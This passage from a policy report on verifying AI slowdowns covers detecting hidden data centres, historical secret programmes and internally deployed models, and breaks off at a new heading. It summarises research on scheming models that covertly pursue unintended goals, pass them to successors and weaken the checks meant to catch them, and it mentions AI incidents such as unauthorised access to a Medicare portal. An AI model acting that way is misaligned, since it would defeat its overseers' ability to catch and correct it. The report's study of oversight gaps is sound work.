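| 100 H100e | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of American businesses | No distinctive sign | No distinctive sign |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | A building with chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Hospitals, supermarkets, cold stores and thousands of data centres | Hard to find | Very hard to find |
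| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers beside a small building | Factories, cryptocurrency mines and 335 to 1,325 data centres | Mostly detectable, mainly by satellite | Might escape notice |
| 100,000 H100e | 100 to 200 MW | A large industrial site | Heavy industry and the biggest data centres | Detectable | Difficult to hide, but nobody can exclude it |

The limit of 10 megawatts rests mainly on one analysis, in which Joshua Clymer tested an automatic classifier that picks out data centres in satellite images. The classifier recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed four smaller ones, the largest of which had a capacity of 3.2 megawatts. His sample apparently included no other sites below 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be anywhere between 3.2 and 10 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that more effort, or a government's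 better satellites, might reveal smaller sites.

False alarms are a separate difficulty. The world may have up to 30,000 data centres with a capacity of a megawatt or more. If analysts wrongly flagged only 1% of them, they could have 300 innocent sites to investigate. Investigators can check sites in their own country, given enough time, but each false alarm abroad means accusing another government or sending an agent.

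Scher and Thiergart are less optimistic about searching for sites. They think it may work if only data centres with more than 50,000 AI chips matter. A site with 5,000 H100s draws about 6 megawatts, roughly as much as 5,500 American homes, which they consider too little to reveal the site. Their limit is higher than the 10-megawatt figure because they assume a state that spends billions of dollars on avoiding detection, whereas that figure is for sites that nobody is hiding. The two estimates are compatible, since between 10,000 and 50,000 H100e an ordinary data centre would probably be visible and a hidden one might not be.

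When a state spreads one training run over 20 sites of 5,000 chips, each site is harder to find, but investigators have 20 chances to find one. If every site had an independent 5% chance of discovery, the chance of finding at least one would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Investigators who found one could also question its staff and trace its purchases. Dividing the chips therefore does much less to hide the project than the size of a single site suggests, unless the chance of finding each site is close to zero.

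How much compute fits under the 10-megawatt limit depends on the chips. By Epoch's figures, Colossus 2 needs about 0.84 kilowatts per H100e, and Huawei's site at Horinger needs about 2.1 because Huawei's chips are less efficient. A data centre with 10 megawatts for its computers could have about 12,000 H100e at Colossus 2's rate, but fewer than 5,000 at Horinger's. A Chinese project that relied on domestic chips would become visible with less than half as much compute.

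Better chips, however, would increase the amount of compute that could be hidden. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that AI chips' performance per watt grows by a factor of 1.6 every year. At that rate, the compute in a site of fixed power grows about tenfold in five years (1.6⁵ ≈ 10.5), and a building that satellites might overlook could contain 100,000 H100e. Only a project that could still buy new chips would benefit. If a government had set chips aside before an agreement and could not replace them, its heat and power use would be as visible as on the first day.

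### Data centres on the seabed

Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) ask in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* whether a state could train a frontier model under the sea, where cold water would carry away the heat and satellites would have no building to photograph.

Small underwater data centres already exist, in sealed capsules with a cable to the shore for power and data. Microsoft ran one with 864 servers off Orkney from 2018 to 2020. Fewer than 1% of its servers failed, about an eighth of the usual rate on land. The Chinese company Highlander operates commercial modules off Hainan. But Microsoft's capsule drew only 0.24 megawatts, and Teague and colleagues estimate that a cluster of 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 megawatts. That means 75 to 100 capsules, each drawing about 2 megawatts, which is more power than anyone has verifiably put on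 the seabed.

The main difficulty with an underwater cluster would be maintenance, not power or cooling. Submarine cables already carry far more electricity than it would need. But large training runs need constant attention from people who can unplug a faulty part, clean an optical connector or replace a cable. Meta's run for its largest Llama 3 model used 16,384 H100s and had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of chips, a cluster of 100,000 would have one about every half hour. A technician on land can walk over to the rack, but an underwater operator would have to raise the capsule or install a great deal of spare equipment from the start.

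Teague and colleagues conclude that a rich state could do it, at a high price and with long delays, but that it would make sense only if secrecy mattered more than efficiency. They expect a state intent on secrecy would find it easier to hide a data centre on land.

The sea conceals a finished cluster quite well. Its heat would be noticeable at the surface only in shallow, calm water. A microphone could pick up the hum of its transformers only from within about 5 to 20 kilometres, which usually means inside the country's territorial waters. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequency, so the sound alone would be weak evidence. Satellite photographs and radar images cannot show a running cluster at that depth.

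Teague and colleagues think that anyone watching shipyards and ships would be much more likely to discover an underwater cluster during construction or repairs than while it was running. Only about 14 to 17 countries can build full-sized submarines, and the cluster's capsules would have to come from the same kind of shipyard. About 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of them can lay the heavy power cables that a large cluster needs. These ships normally broadcast their positions, and radar satellites can look for ships that stop broadcasting. Maintenance would also keep bringing ships back to the same spot.

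Their estimates of sound and heat are rough, and they admit that factory production of capsules would make watching a few shipyards less useful. But construction can also be watched on land. Trucks, cranes and hundreds of workers come to a site during construction, and satellite companies keep old photographs, so an analyst who becomes suspicious years later can look back at how the building went up.

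### Adding up the chances

No single method is reliable enough, so most proposals combine several. Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. One uses security features inside the chips, and two use attached devices that record data passing between chips or measure quantities such as power use. The other three are whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues mention satellite images only as a less robust supplement, while Koopmanschap and Barten rely mainly on them to find large sites.

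The difference comes from what each pair of methods has to detect. Most violations in Baker and colleagues' framework could take place in declared data centres, where a photograph of the roof would not reveal them. They also warn that a verification system is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheat will choose the route least likely to be detected. More ways of finding secret buildings would therefore not help catch a firm that misuses a known one.

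Chip-based verification relies on devices that can show a registered chip has stayed in place and done what its owner declared, but a chip that was never registered has no such device. Many of these devices also need years of development. Finding a hidden project would therefore depend mostly on measures that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes and interviews, which governments could introduce fairly soon. Scher and Thiergart expect these two measures to be effective. Baker and colleagues are less sure, because so much depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are.

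Several detection methods can be useful together even if each one is unreliable. Suppose that satellite analysts, customs officers, an intelligence agency, journalists and the project's own staff each have a 10% chance per year of exposing a hidden project. If these chances are independent, the probability that all five miss it in one year is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the probability of exposure is 41%. Over three years there are 15 chances to find it, and the probability of exposure rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁵, or 79%, so a government that started a three-year project would be taking a large risk.

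The five sources are unlikely to be independent, though. Aerial and satellite photographs show the same roof. A journalist's story may begin with a customs officer's tip, in which case the two count as one source. Koopmanschap and Barten treat photographs and electricity records as independent, and physically they are, but a small site has both less cooling equipment to photograph and a smaller electricity bill. The three sources that depend on people share a weakness too, because a small, well-vetted staff includes fewer potential whistleblowers, and inspectors would interview, and spies would try to recruit, the same loyal employees.

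Such links can greatly reduce the chance of exposure. In the table, each source still has a 10% chance of exposing a project in the first year, and only the connection between the sources changes. The last row assumes that half of all hidden projects are careless, so each source has a 20% chance per year of exposing them, and that the other half are hidden too well for any source to find.

| How the sources are connected | Exposed within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
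|---|---|---|---|
| All five are independent | 41% | 79% | More than 99% |
| They amount to two independent sources | 19% | 47% | 88% |
| They always succeed or fail together | 10% | 27% | 65% |
| Half the projects are careless, half undetectable | 34% | 48% | 50% |

The 10% is invented, and secret programmes in other fields are the nearest thing to evidence about the real rate. In the table, though, the connections matter as much as the rate. In the first three rows, a project becomes steadily more likely to be found the longer it runs. A laboratory that needs more than ten years to catch up, as in *AI 2040*, would probably not stay hidden, even if all the sources succeeded or failed together. In the last row, investigators find nearly all the careless projects within three years but never find the others, however long they search.

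The same figures can be used to estimate how likely a hidden project is after a search finds nothing. Suppose someone initially puts the chance that a particular government has a hidden project at 20%, and three years of searching turn up nothing. If the five sources are independent, the probability should fall to about 5%. If they always fail together, it falls only to 15%, and if half of all projects are undetectable, it falls to 11%. Firms deciding whether to trust a rival's restraint will usually disagree about which of these cases applies, because settling the question would require knowing how many projects have gone undetected.

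## What secret work in other fields shows

Nobody can measure how often hidden AI projects are exposed, because there is no record of them. Secret work in other fields is better documented. Three governments ran large secret weapons programmes in breach of treaties, Bitcoin miners in China kept operating after a ban, and a biologist secretly edited human embryos. But in the 1970s, biologists kept a promise to hold off on certain experiments although nobody was checking.

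### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It forbids countries to develop, produce, test or transfer biological weapons, according to a summary from the University of Maryland (2019). It has no inspectors. The Soviet Union signed it but was already breaking it when it took effect.

The Soviet Union decided between 1969 and 1971 to build a new biological weapons programme around genetic engineering, according to Zilinskas (2016) in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that five military facilities and nearly 50 civilian institutes and factories took part. Many of the civilian sites belonged to Biopreparat, which passed for a pharmaceutical organisation. The Federation of American Scientists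 cites an estimate of more than 40,000 workers, including 9,000 scientists. Alibek, who helped run Biopreparat, describes more than 40 sites in Russia and Kazakhstan in his memoir, *Biohazard*.

Satellites could photograph these buildings, but equipment for growing anthrax looks much like equipment for making vaccines. The standard history of the programme, quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, calls American intelligence about it in the 1970s "meager and often of dubious value". Even after anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 and killed at least 66 people, outsiders disagreed about the cause. The American government publicly raised its suspicions the next year, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found that explanation plausible.

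In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain. He revealed an effort ten times larger than British and American intelligence had estimated. His account led the American president and two successive British prime ministers to challenge Mikhail Gorbachev, according to his obituary in The Guardian (2001). Alibek defected in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted the breach and ordered the programme to stop. A senior insider had first talked 14 years after the treaty took effect, and the government confessed three years later. Western agencies had also learned about an earlier Soviet programme, begun in 1928, through human sources. Zilinskas describes how two German intelligence officers captured in 1945 passed on what Soviet prisoners of war had told them.

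Soviet leaders decided to expand their offensive programme at about the time President Nixon ended the American one in November 1969. The timing makes this look like restraint that backfired, but former staff gave Zilinskas a different explanation, which centred on Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious biochemist who feared that Soviet biology was falling far behind and wanted money for it. Zilinskas thinks Ovchinnikov probably argued that the American military would use genetic engineering to make new weapons. He is said, perhaps apocryphally, to have remarked that the Communist Party's leaders would never pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support."

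Soviet leaders apparently either didn't believe that the Americans had stopped developing biological weapons or didn't care. The Soviet programme continued despite American restraint, but this doesn't show that the restraint caused it. The documents are still classified, so nobody outside the Russian government can check how much Nixon's decision mattered.

### Undeclared nuclear work in Iraq and Iran

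Iraq and Iran had both joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which countries without nuclear weapons promise not to make any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that these countries haven't diverted the nuclear material they declare. Until the 1990s, though, the inspectors mostly visited sites that governments had declared.

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq began a secret programme to enrich uranium, which means concentrating the form that a bomb needs. Over about nine years it spent billions of dollars, employed several thousand people and built industrial plants that separated uranium with huge electromagnets. It did some of the research at Tuwaitha, a nuclear centre that IAEA inspectors visited about twice a year to check the declared reactor fuel. In November 1990 the inspectors again found all of that fuel, but they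 didn't see the secret work in other buildings on the site.

Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War exposed the programme. In April 1991 the United Nations Security Council ordered Iraq to give up its nuclear weapons work and admit inspectors with much wider powers. A defector told American officials about the magnets, and in June inspectors photographed trucks carrying some of them away while Iraqi guards fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme in July. The IAEA later found no sign that the country had made more than a few grams of weapons-usable material by its own methods.

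In August 1990 Iraq started a crash effort to build a single bomb from its declared reactor fuel. Even these inspectors did not learn the full extent of this effort until 1995, after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected.

In 1985 Iran began research on centrifuges, the fast-spinning cylinders that most countries now use to enrich uranium. In August 2002 an opposition group in exile publicly named Natanz as the site of a secret nuclear plant, where Iran was building halls for more than 50,000 centrifuges. Western intelligence agencies were probably already watching the site, but the public and most governments did not know about it. In November 2003 the IAEA reported that Iran had hidden its centrifuge work for 18 years.

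The huge building site was arguably legal, because the rules Iran had accepted required it to report a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Iran's clearest breaches were much smaller. In 1991 it imported less than two tonnes of uranium without telling the IAEA, and it later used some of that uranium to test centrifuges in a workshop in Tehran. Outsiders discovered these breaches largely because the building site had drawn their attention.

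The IAEA's governing board reported Iran to the Security Council in 2006, and sanctions followed. The failure in Iraq had already led the IAEA to adopt the Additional Protocol in 1997. This voluntary agreement lets inspectors ask to visit undeclared places and test surfaces for traces of nuclear material.

### Bitcoin mining after China's ban

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that guess numbers until a guess meets a target. The first miner to succeed adds the next batch of transactions to the currency's public record and receives new bitcoins. A miner's hashrate is the number of guesses it makes per second, usually given in exahashes per second (EH/s). An exahash is a billion billion guesses.

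China ordered cryptocurrency miners to stop in June 2021. In September its planning commission banned new mining projects and announced that it would consider the ban when assessing how well local governments saved energy, according to Xinhua's *China to tighten clampdown on virtual currency mining* (2021). China Justice Observer explains that the same notice barred companies from disguising mines as data centres.

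The best evidence of what happened comes from the University of Cambridge, which collected location data from large mining pools, groups of miners who share their earnings. China's share of the world's hashrate had already fallen from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, as Rauchs (2021), in *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus*, reports. His data covered about 37% of the network. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) continues the series:

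| Month | China's reported share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| April 2021, before the ban | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22.29% |
| January 2022 | 21.11% |

More than a fifth of the world's mining is unlikely to have stopped and then restarted within a month. The Cambridge researchers think many miners carried on throughout and used foreign internet addresses until they felt safer. Their data also placed about 3% of mining in Germany and 2% in Ireland, where they knew of no significant mines. The zero therefore measures how well miners hid their location during those two months, and is little evidence of how many had switched off.

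The same data allow a rough estimate of how much Chinese mining survived the ban. The American figures imply a world total of about 149 EH/s in January 2021 and 188 EH/s a year later. If the April 2021 total was close to January's, China had roughly 69 EH/s before the ban and 40 EH/s after it, so somewhat less than 60% of the old capacity was still running or had been replaced.

More of the mining moved abroad openly. American hashrate rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022, an increase larger than all the mining then reported in China. The worldwide total had almost recovered by the end of December. Bitcoin's design helps explain this. According to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Cambridge Digital Mining Industry Report* (2025), the network adjusts the difficulty of the guessing about every two weeks to issue new coins at a nearly constant rate. Each remaining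 machine therefore earned more when Chinese machines went offline.

China still has a large underground Bitcoin mining industry. Hashrate Index, a data service run by the mining company Luxor, put China's share of global mining capacity at 14.1% in late 2025 (*Global Hashrate Heatmap Update*, 2025). Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026) reports that the share fell to 11.7% after about 400,000 machines in Xinjiang went offline that December. By the third quarter of 2026 it was 12.2%, or about 115 exahashes per second. Philpot attributes a year-long decline in China's capacity to enforcement in Xinjiang.

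Bitcoin mining companies that answered a Cambridge survey in 2024 needed 7.3 gigawatts for 268 EH/s. At the same efficiency, 115 EH/s would need about 3.1 gigawatts, at least 15 times as much as a site with 100,000 H100e. The Chinese state controls its electricity grid and has had five years to find these machines, so some officials are probably ignoring them. A ban can leave a lot of activity in place if the people who should enforce it benefit from not doing so.

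Governments can also exempt themselves from their own bans. Venezuela reaffirmed a total ban on cryptocurrency mining in May 2026, but its estimated hashrate rose by about a fifth that quarter. Philpot quotes a specialist who believes the state runs most of the country's mines.

### The gene-edited babies

In December 2015 the organisers of an international summit in Washington declared that it would be irresponsible to start a pregnancy with a gene-edited embryo until researchers had resolved the safety questions and society broadly agreed. Chinese guidelines from 2003 also prohibited it but set no clear penalty. He Jiankui, a biophysicist at a university in Shenzhen, still started pregnancies with human embryos in which he had altered a gene called CCR5, hoping to make the children resistant to HIV.

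According to investigators from Guangdong province, He Jiankui assembled a team in June 2016, forged an ethics approval and began recruiting couples in March 2017. Eight couples volunteered, and one later dropped out. Twin girls were born in 2018 and a third child in 2019. The work needed little more than a laboratory and the help of fertility doctors. Several American scientists knew of his plans or of the first pregnancy, and some advised him against going ahead, but none disclosed the work publicly.

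He kept the secret for almost two and a half years and then largely revealed it himself. He had prepared videos, spoken to the Associated Press and sent a paper to a journal, and he was due to speak at a second summit in Hong Kong. On 25 November 2018, days before the talk, a reporter for MIT Technology Review found his project in a Chinese register of clinical trials. He released the videos the same day. In December 2019 a court in Shenzhen sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him three million yuan. It also convicted two colleagues. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021.

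### A pause that held

In July 1974 eleven American scientists, led by the biochemist Paul Berg, published a letter about recombinant DNA, which is DNA joined from different organisms. They asked colleagues everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from tumour viruses or other animal viruses into DNA that could multiply inside bacteria. Nobody had to comply, and no inspectors visited laboratories.

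The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 150 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to let most of the work resume, with stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much American biology, turned the agreement into guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. Berg later wrote that scientists everywhere had observed the pause, and no breach has come to light.

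The promise was easy to keep because it was short and covered only a few experiments, which few laboratories could then carry out. A biologist could also benefit from a forbidden result only by publishing it, which would have revealed the breach.

The temptation grew once the work became more valuable. In early 1977 a respected laboratory at the University of California, San Francisco, which was competing to isolate the insulin gene, used a piece of bacterial DNA that the NIH had not yet certified as safe. This broke rules that the laboratory's own profession had helped to write. The team said it had destroyed the results and repeated the work with approved material, but the public learned of the episode only when a journalist reported it in September.

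In 1973, Soviet officials issued a secret decree to develop the same technology for weapons. The decree came before the Western pause, so the pause could not have caused or prevented it. The pause worked among people who had reason to trust one another's published results, while a military programme continued outside that group.

### Comparing the cases

The table compares the cases on the four features that seem most likely to affect how long secret work can stay hidden.

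| Case | Physical footprint | Insiders | Must the result be sold or published to pay off? | Inspections | Time hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet biological weapons | About 50 sites, many disguised as civilian | Tens of thousands | No | None | 14 years after the treaty took effect |
| Iraq | Several large industrial plants | Several thousand | No | Declared material only | About 9 years |
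| Iran | Workshops, then one very large plant | Unknown | No | Declared material only | 17 years |
| Chinese Bitcoin mining | Many scattered sites using gigawatts in total | Unknown, in many small crews | Sold, but the sale need not identify the miner | Police and local officials | Existence: months; many locations: still hidden |
| Gene-edited babies | A laboratory and fertility clinics | A small team and a few confidants | Published, to win recognition | Ethics review, which He evaded by forgery | Almost 2.5 years |
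| Recombinant DNA pause | Ordinary laboratories | A few research groups | Published | None | No known breach |

The size of a secret programme is a poor guide to how long it stays secret. The Soviet programme was one of the largest, and it stayed secret because its buildings had an innocent explanation. A data centre used for hidden AI training would also be easier to explain than a uranium plant, because it would look just like thousands of legitimate data centres.

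The number of insiders is an even worse predictor of leaks, at least in a closed country. If 40,000 people worked on Soviet biological weapons for 14 years, the programme had one senior defector in 560,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a company with 5,000 employees would suffer a comparable leak about once in 112 years. This is implausible for a technology company, because Soviet workers could not easily leave the country or speak to a foreign reporter, and most of them knew only a small part of the programme. Wasil and colleagues suggest paying insiders for verified information, but they warn that a determined government might prevent its staff from contacting anyone.

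The purpose of the secret work seems to have mattered more. Weapons are useful to a government that tells nobody about them, and all three weapons programmes lasted for many years. He Jiankui wanted recognition, which required revealing what he had done. Miners had to sell their bitcoins, but a buyer doesn't need to know where the coins came from. An AI company that wants to sell its best model has to show it to customers, but a company or government that uses the model only for its own research, spying or trading can benefit without telling anyone.

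Inspections worked badly when inspectors checked only what they were shown and much better when they could choose where to look. The IAEA visited Iraq for years without noticing its secret nuclear weapons programme. With wider powers and a defector's information, the agency uncovered the main enrichment work within a few months.

The three weapons programmes stayed hidden for 14, 9 and 17 years, which gives a rough yearly chance of exposure of 7.5% (three exposures in 40 years). At that rate, a hidden AI project would have a 21% chance of exposure within three years and a 54% chance within ten. The three-year figure is a little below the lowest one in the earlier table, 27%.

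Three programmes are far too few for a precise figure, and the estimate depends on what counts as exposure. If the Soviet programme counts as exposed in 1980, when the American government first made its suspicions public, its 14 years become 5 and the rate rises to almost 10%. Commercial satellites and online records should also make exposure more likely today than in the 1980s. But the estimate uses only programmes that somebody eventually found, which biases it upwards.

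### The nearest match for each setting

A firm that secretly breaks its promise would most resemble Iraq at Tuwaitha, where inspectors were on the site but had no reason to enter the buildings where the forbidden nuclear work was done. An evaluator who sees only the training runs a company chooses to show is in much the same position. However, Iraq could imprison staff who talked, while an AI company's employees can resign and go to a newspaper. But the IAEA also had a legal right to inspect, whereas today's evaluators need the company's permission, which it could withdraw.

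The closest parallel to companies outside an agreement is the Bitcoin miners who moved to the United States and Kazakhstan. They show how fast an activity can resume in places that allow it. But Bitcoin's rules gave the earnings of machines that left the network to those that remained, which ensured that almost all the lost mining would be replaced. Nothing guarantees such a high leakage rate in AI development. Chinese AI companies also don't have to move, so their growth would be harder to attribute to other companies' restraint than the sudden mining boom in Kazakhstan was.

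A secret state AI programme would most closely resemble the Soviet biological weapons programme, since both could hide behind a legitimate industry and benefit the government without publicity. But an AI laboratory cannot multiply its chips the way a biological weapons laboratory can grow more of its key material from a small sample. In this respect an AI programme is closer to Iraq's and Iran's nuclear work, which depended on specialised foreign equipment that suppliers and spies could trace.

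Two cases may be comparable to small, scattered AI groups. Chinese cryptocurrency miners show that many small operators can survive a ban for years. But mining divides into independent pieces, so a thousand separate miners earn as much as one mine of the same total size. Unconnected AI groups cannot combine the work of their chips in that way. He Jiankui shows what one determined scientist with a small team can do when the technique is already available and cheap. His case would be a better comparison for altering an open-weight model than for training a new one.

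Scientists kept their word during the recombinant DNA pause, so it doesn't match any of the four settings. It is the best precedent for the voluntary AI commitments, but AI companies, unlike those scientists, have billions of dollars at stake and can profit from work they never publish.

### The programmes nobody found

This section can describe only secret programmes that eventually came to light, so any rate of exposure calculated from them is likely to be too high. A small example shows by how much.

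The secrets kept longest are the most likely to be missing from the historical record, so known cases make exposure look more likely than it is. Suppose 100 governments start secret programmes in the same year, each with a 5% chance of exposure every year. After 20 years, about 64 would be known and 36 still hidden. The known ones would have stayed secret for about nine years on average. A historian who looked only at those would estimate the chance of exposure at about 11% a year, more than twice the true rate.

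South Africa built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before President F. W. de Klerk disclosed them in 1993. Other governments had suspected a weapons programme since the 1970s, but without his disclosure they might never have proved it existed or confirmed how many bombs there were. South Africa built the bombs before it joined the non-proliferation treaty, so it wasn't in breach, but a government that was breaking a treaty would have had even less reason to confess.

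Outsiders also know little about parts of the programmes that have been discovered. Nearly everything they know about the Soviet biological weapons programme comes from Biopreparat, its civilian half. Zilinskas notes that even Biopreparat's managers had no access to the highest-level decisions, and that Russia still keeps its military biological institutes closed. Surveys of a hidden industry also leave parts out. Respondents to the Cambridge survey of Bitcoin mining companies accounted for almost half of the world's hashrate and reported operations in 23 countries, but not in China, which Luxor ranks third in the world.

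People who quietly keep their promises also leave little trace. Historians write about Asilomar because it was famous, but nobody counts the dangerous experiments that scientists decided on their own not to do. The record probably understates both how often people keep such promises and how often they break them without being caught.

People who know that earlier searches failed can overcorrect. American analysts had missed Iraq's nuclear weapons programme before 1991, so in 2002 they were inclined to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq had become better at hiding. The United States invaded in 2003, and its inspectors searched the country for more than a year. They concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended the programme in 1991 and had not restarted it.

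## Work that is unmonitored without being hidden

Even a thorough search for secret laboratories would miss much AI development that no outsider examines, because it happens at known locations. Leading firms use models they have not released. People outside the firms that made them modify models whose weights anyone can download. Many other developers have not joined any of the 2026 agreements and continue as before. None of these groups needs a hidden building or staff who can keep a secret for years.

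### Models that stay inside the firm

A company that trains a new model can use it internally long before customers see it. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) call a system internally deployed when only its developer can use it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a report for Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, they expect developers to keep a growing number of systems to themselves, especially the most capable ones, and possibly for as long as those systems are in use.

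Their argument starts with researchers, the scarcest labour in an AI company. A model that could do the researchers' job might turn a staff of hundreds into the equivalent of tens of millions. The company could then gain more by using the model itself than by selling access, which would also let competitors use it. In a race where the winner might take nearly everything, a firm would have good reason to keep its best system off the market and say little about it.

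An internal model may also have weaker safeguards than a product. Firms train commercial models to refuse harmful requests, partly to protect their reputation with customers, but refusals can make a model less useful. Firms face less pressure to add safeguards when the users are their own employees. Researchers already work with "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. An internal model might also be able to read and change the company's code and start training runs, none of which a customer's chatbot can do.

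Stix and colleagues worry about two outcomes in particular. In one, a company unknowingly lets a scheming model, which covertly pursues goals its developers didn't intend, help build its successors. The model could then pass its goals on or weaken the checks meant to catch it. In the other, a company's internal systems improve so quickly that it gains enormous economic or political power before anyone outside notices.

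Stix and colleagues acknowledge that much of this was speculation, because no public evidence showed what access internal models had. Some of it looks less speculative now. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, cite a later statement of his that AI was writing about that share of Anthropic's internal code. Altman had wanted an automated research intern by September 2026, and OpenAI announced that month that it had one, according to Axios. These are the companies' own descriptions of their progress, but they show that the firms are using AI for AI research, as Stix and colleagues expected.

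There is less evidence that firms will withhold models permanently. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, which imitates voices, in late 2022 and made it publicly available in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, half a year before ChatGPT came out. Both OpenAI cases were delays, and OpenAI spent part of the Voice Engine delay on safety research. A firm that stopped selling its best models would also lose the revenue that pays for its chips. Permanent withholding makes commercial sense only if automated research becomes worth more than the sales, and no firm has shown that yet.

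Even a delay of a few months before release matters, because outsiders learn about AI systems mostly from people who use them. Kwon and Casper list user reports, independent research, press coverage and scrutiny by competitors as the usual sources of information about a released model. An internal model produces none of these. Some laws in Europe and the United States cover internal use, but regulators still depend heavily on what the company chooses to tell them and may not know which systems to ask about.

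Internal models are also hard to audit because they keep changing. Developers release commercial models in numbered versions because customers build software around them and complain if they change without warning. But engineers can retrain an internal model on new data or connect it to other systems whenever they like. If they do this every week, an annual audit covers only one of 52 versions. Evaluators embedded in the company suit this kind of development much better than annual audits.

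What happens inside a firm also shapes the products it later releases. Kwon and Casper call internal deployment "upstream" of external deployment, since a company that uses its best model to design the next one decides how fast public systems improve. A regulator who examined only finished products would therefore see the results of a speed-up in research some time after it began.

### OpenAI's mathematics model

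In 2026 OpenAI told the public a great deal about what one unreleased model had achieved but gave outsiders little chance to examine the model. Its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), published on 8 September, presents a proof by "an internal OpenAI system" that smooth fluid motion, as described by the Navier–Stokes equations, can break down. Mathematicians had tried to settle the question for about 90 years, and it carried a million-dollar prize.

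The public can lag behind a company's internal work. OpenAI had a stronger model working on the Navier–Stokes problem before customers received a weaker one. *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (Willison, 2026) quotes OpenAI's account that the agents found the solution on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first of them started, so the first must have started on 1 or 2 September. GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model OpenAI had offered to customers, came out on 3 September, and Axios describes the internal model as more powerful.

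OpenAI had done this before. Its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* mentions a result from May that came out of testing another unreleased model. By late September, OpenAI said that an internal model had resolved more than 100 open problems in less than a month of training. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts covering 372 families of results, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the accompanying announcement, OpenAI says it is working to release the model responsibly.

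Outsiders can check many of the proofs without the model because OpenAI translated them into Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify each step of an argument. But the computer verifies only the translation. In October, a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean code for the Navier–Stokes proof did not match the accompanying paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a correct solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

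Claims about the model itself are harder to check. OpenAI said that nearly every paper came from a single prompt to a single agent, but it did not publish the prompts. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised people to treat such claims as "unverified" until OpenAI releases the model and others can repeat the results. OpenAI also asked five outside physicists to assess a result on the Yang–Mills equations of particle physics. They said on 10 November that they were satisfied and published about a million lines of Lean code. The 1,147-page written proof remained unpublished, and Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* notes that nobody had said why.

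In a dispute over the Navier–Stokes proof, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University asked whether OpenAI had trained its model on his sessions with Codex, its coding tool. He had worked on the problem for almost a year with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician employed by Anthropic, and they had put their drafts into Codex. By his account, which Willison quotes, he was told that the model did not look up user data, and he got no answer when he asked again about training. His account doesn't establish what was in the training data. Only someone with access to the company's records could answer that question, and an embedded evaluator with such access might have done so in an afternoon.

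The physicists and mathematicians examined the model's answers, which reveal little about its safeguards or what else OpenAI uses it for. OpenAI may also have let safety evaluators study the model, but a published proof cannot confirm that. If it did not, OpenAI was developing a frontier model without monitoring while publicly announcing the results.

### How late the news of incidents can be

Governments and the public may also learn late about incidents involving AI systems. An AI system gained access to an Australian Medicare portal in June 2026, and the Australian government received a report about it roughly three months later, in September. Intrusions during tests of Google's Gemini models occurred in May and were confirmed roughly four months later, also in September.

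A delay this long need not mean that anyone was hiding something, since a developer may take weeks to notice an incident and longer to work out what its system did. Firms had also set themselves few rules about when to disclose incidents. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios in September that the company was working on a formal policy for publicly reporting serious incidents but did not yet have one, and added that "we're not alone in this."

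Late reports are a practical problem for a voluntary slowdown as well as an embarrassment. If firms slow down to give developers time to correct faults, and one firm keeps a fault to itself for four months, every other firm loses some of that time. Competitors also can't be sure whether an agreement is working, because a summer with no reported faults may only mean that the reports haven't arrived.

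### Models that anyone can download

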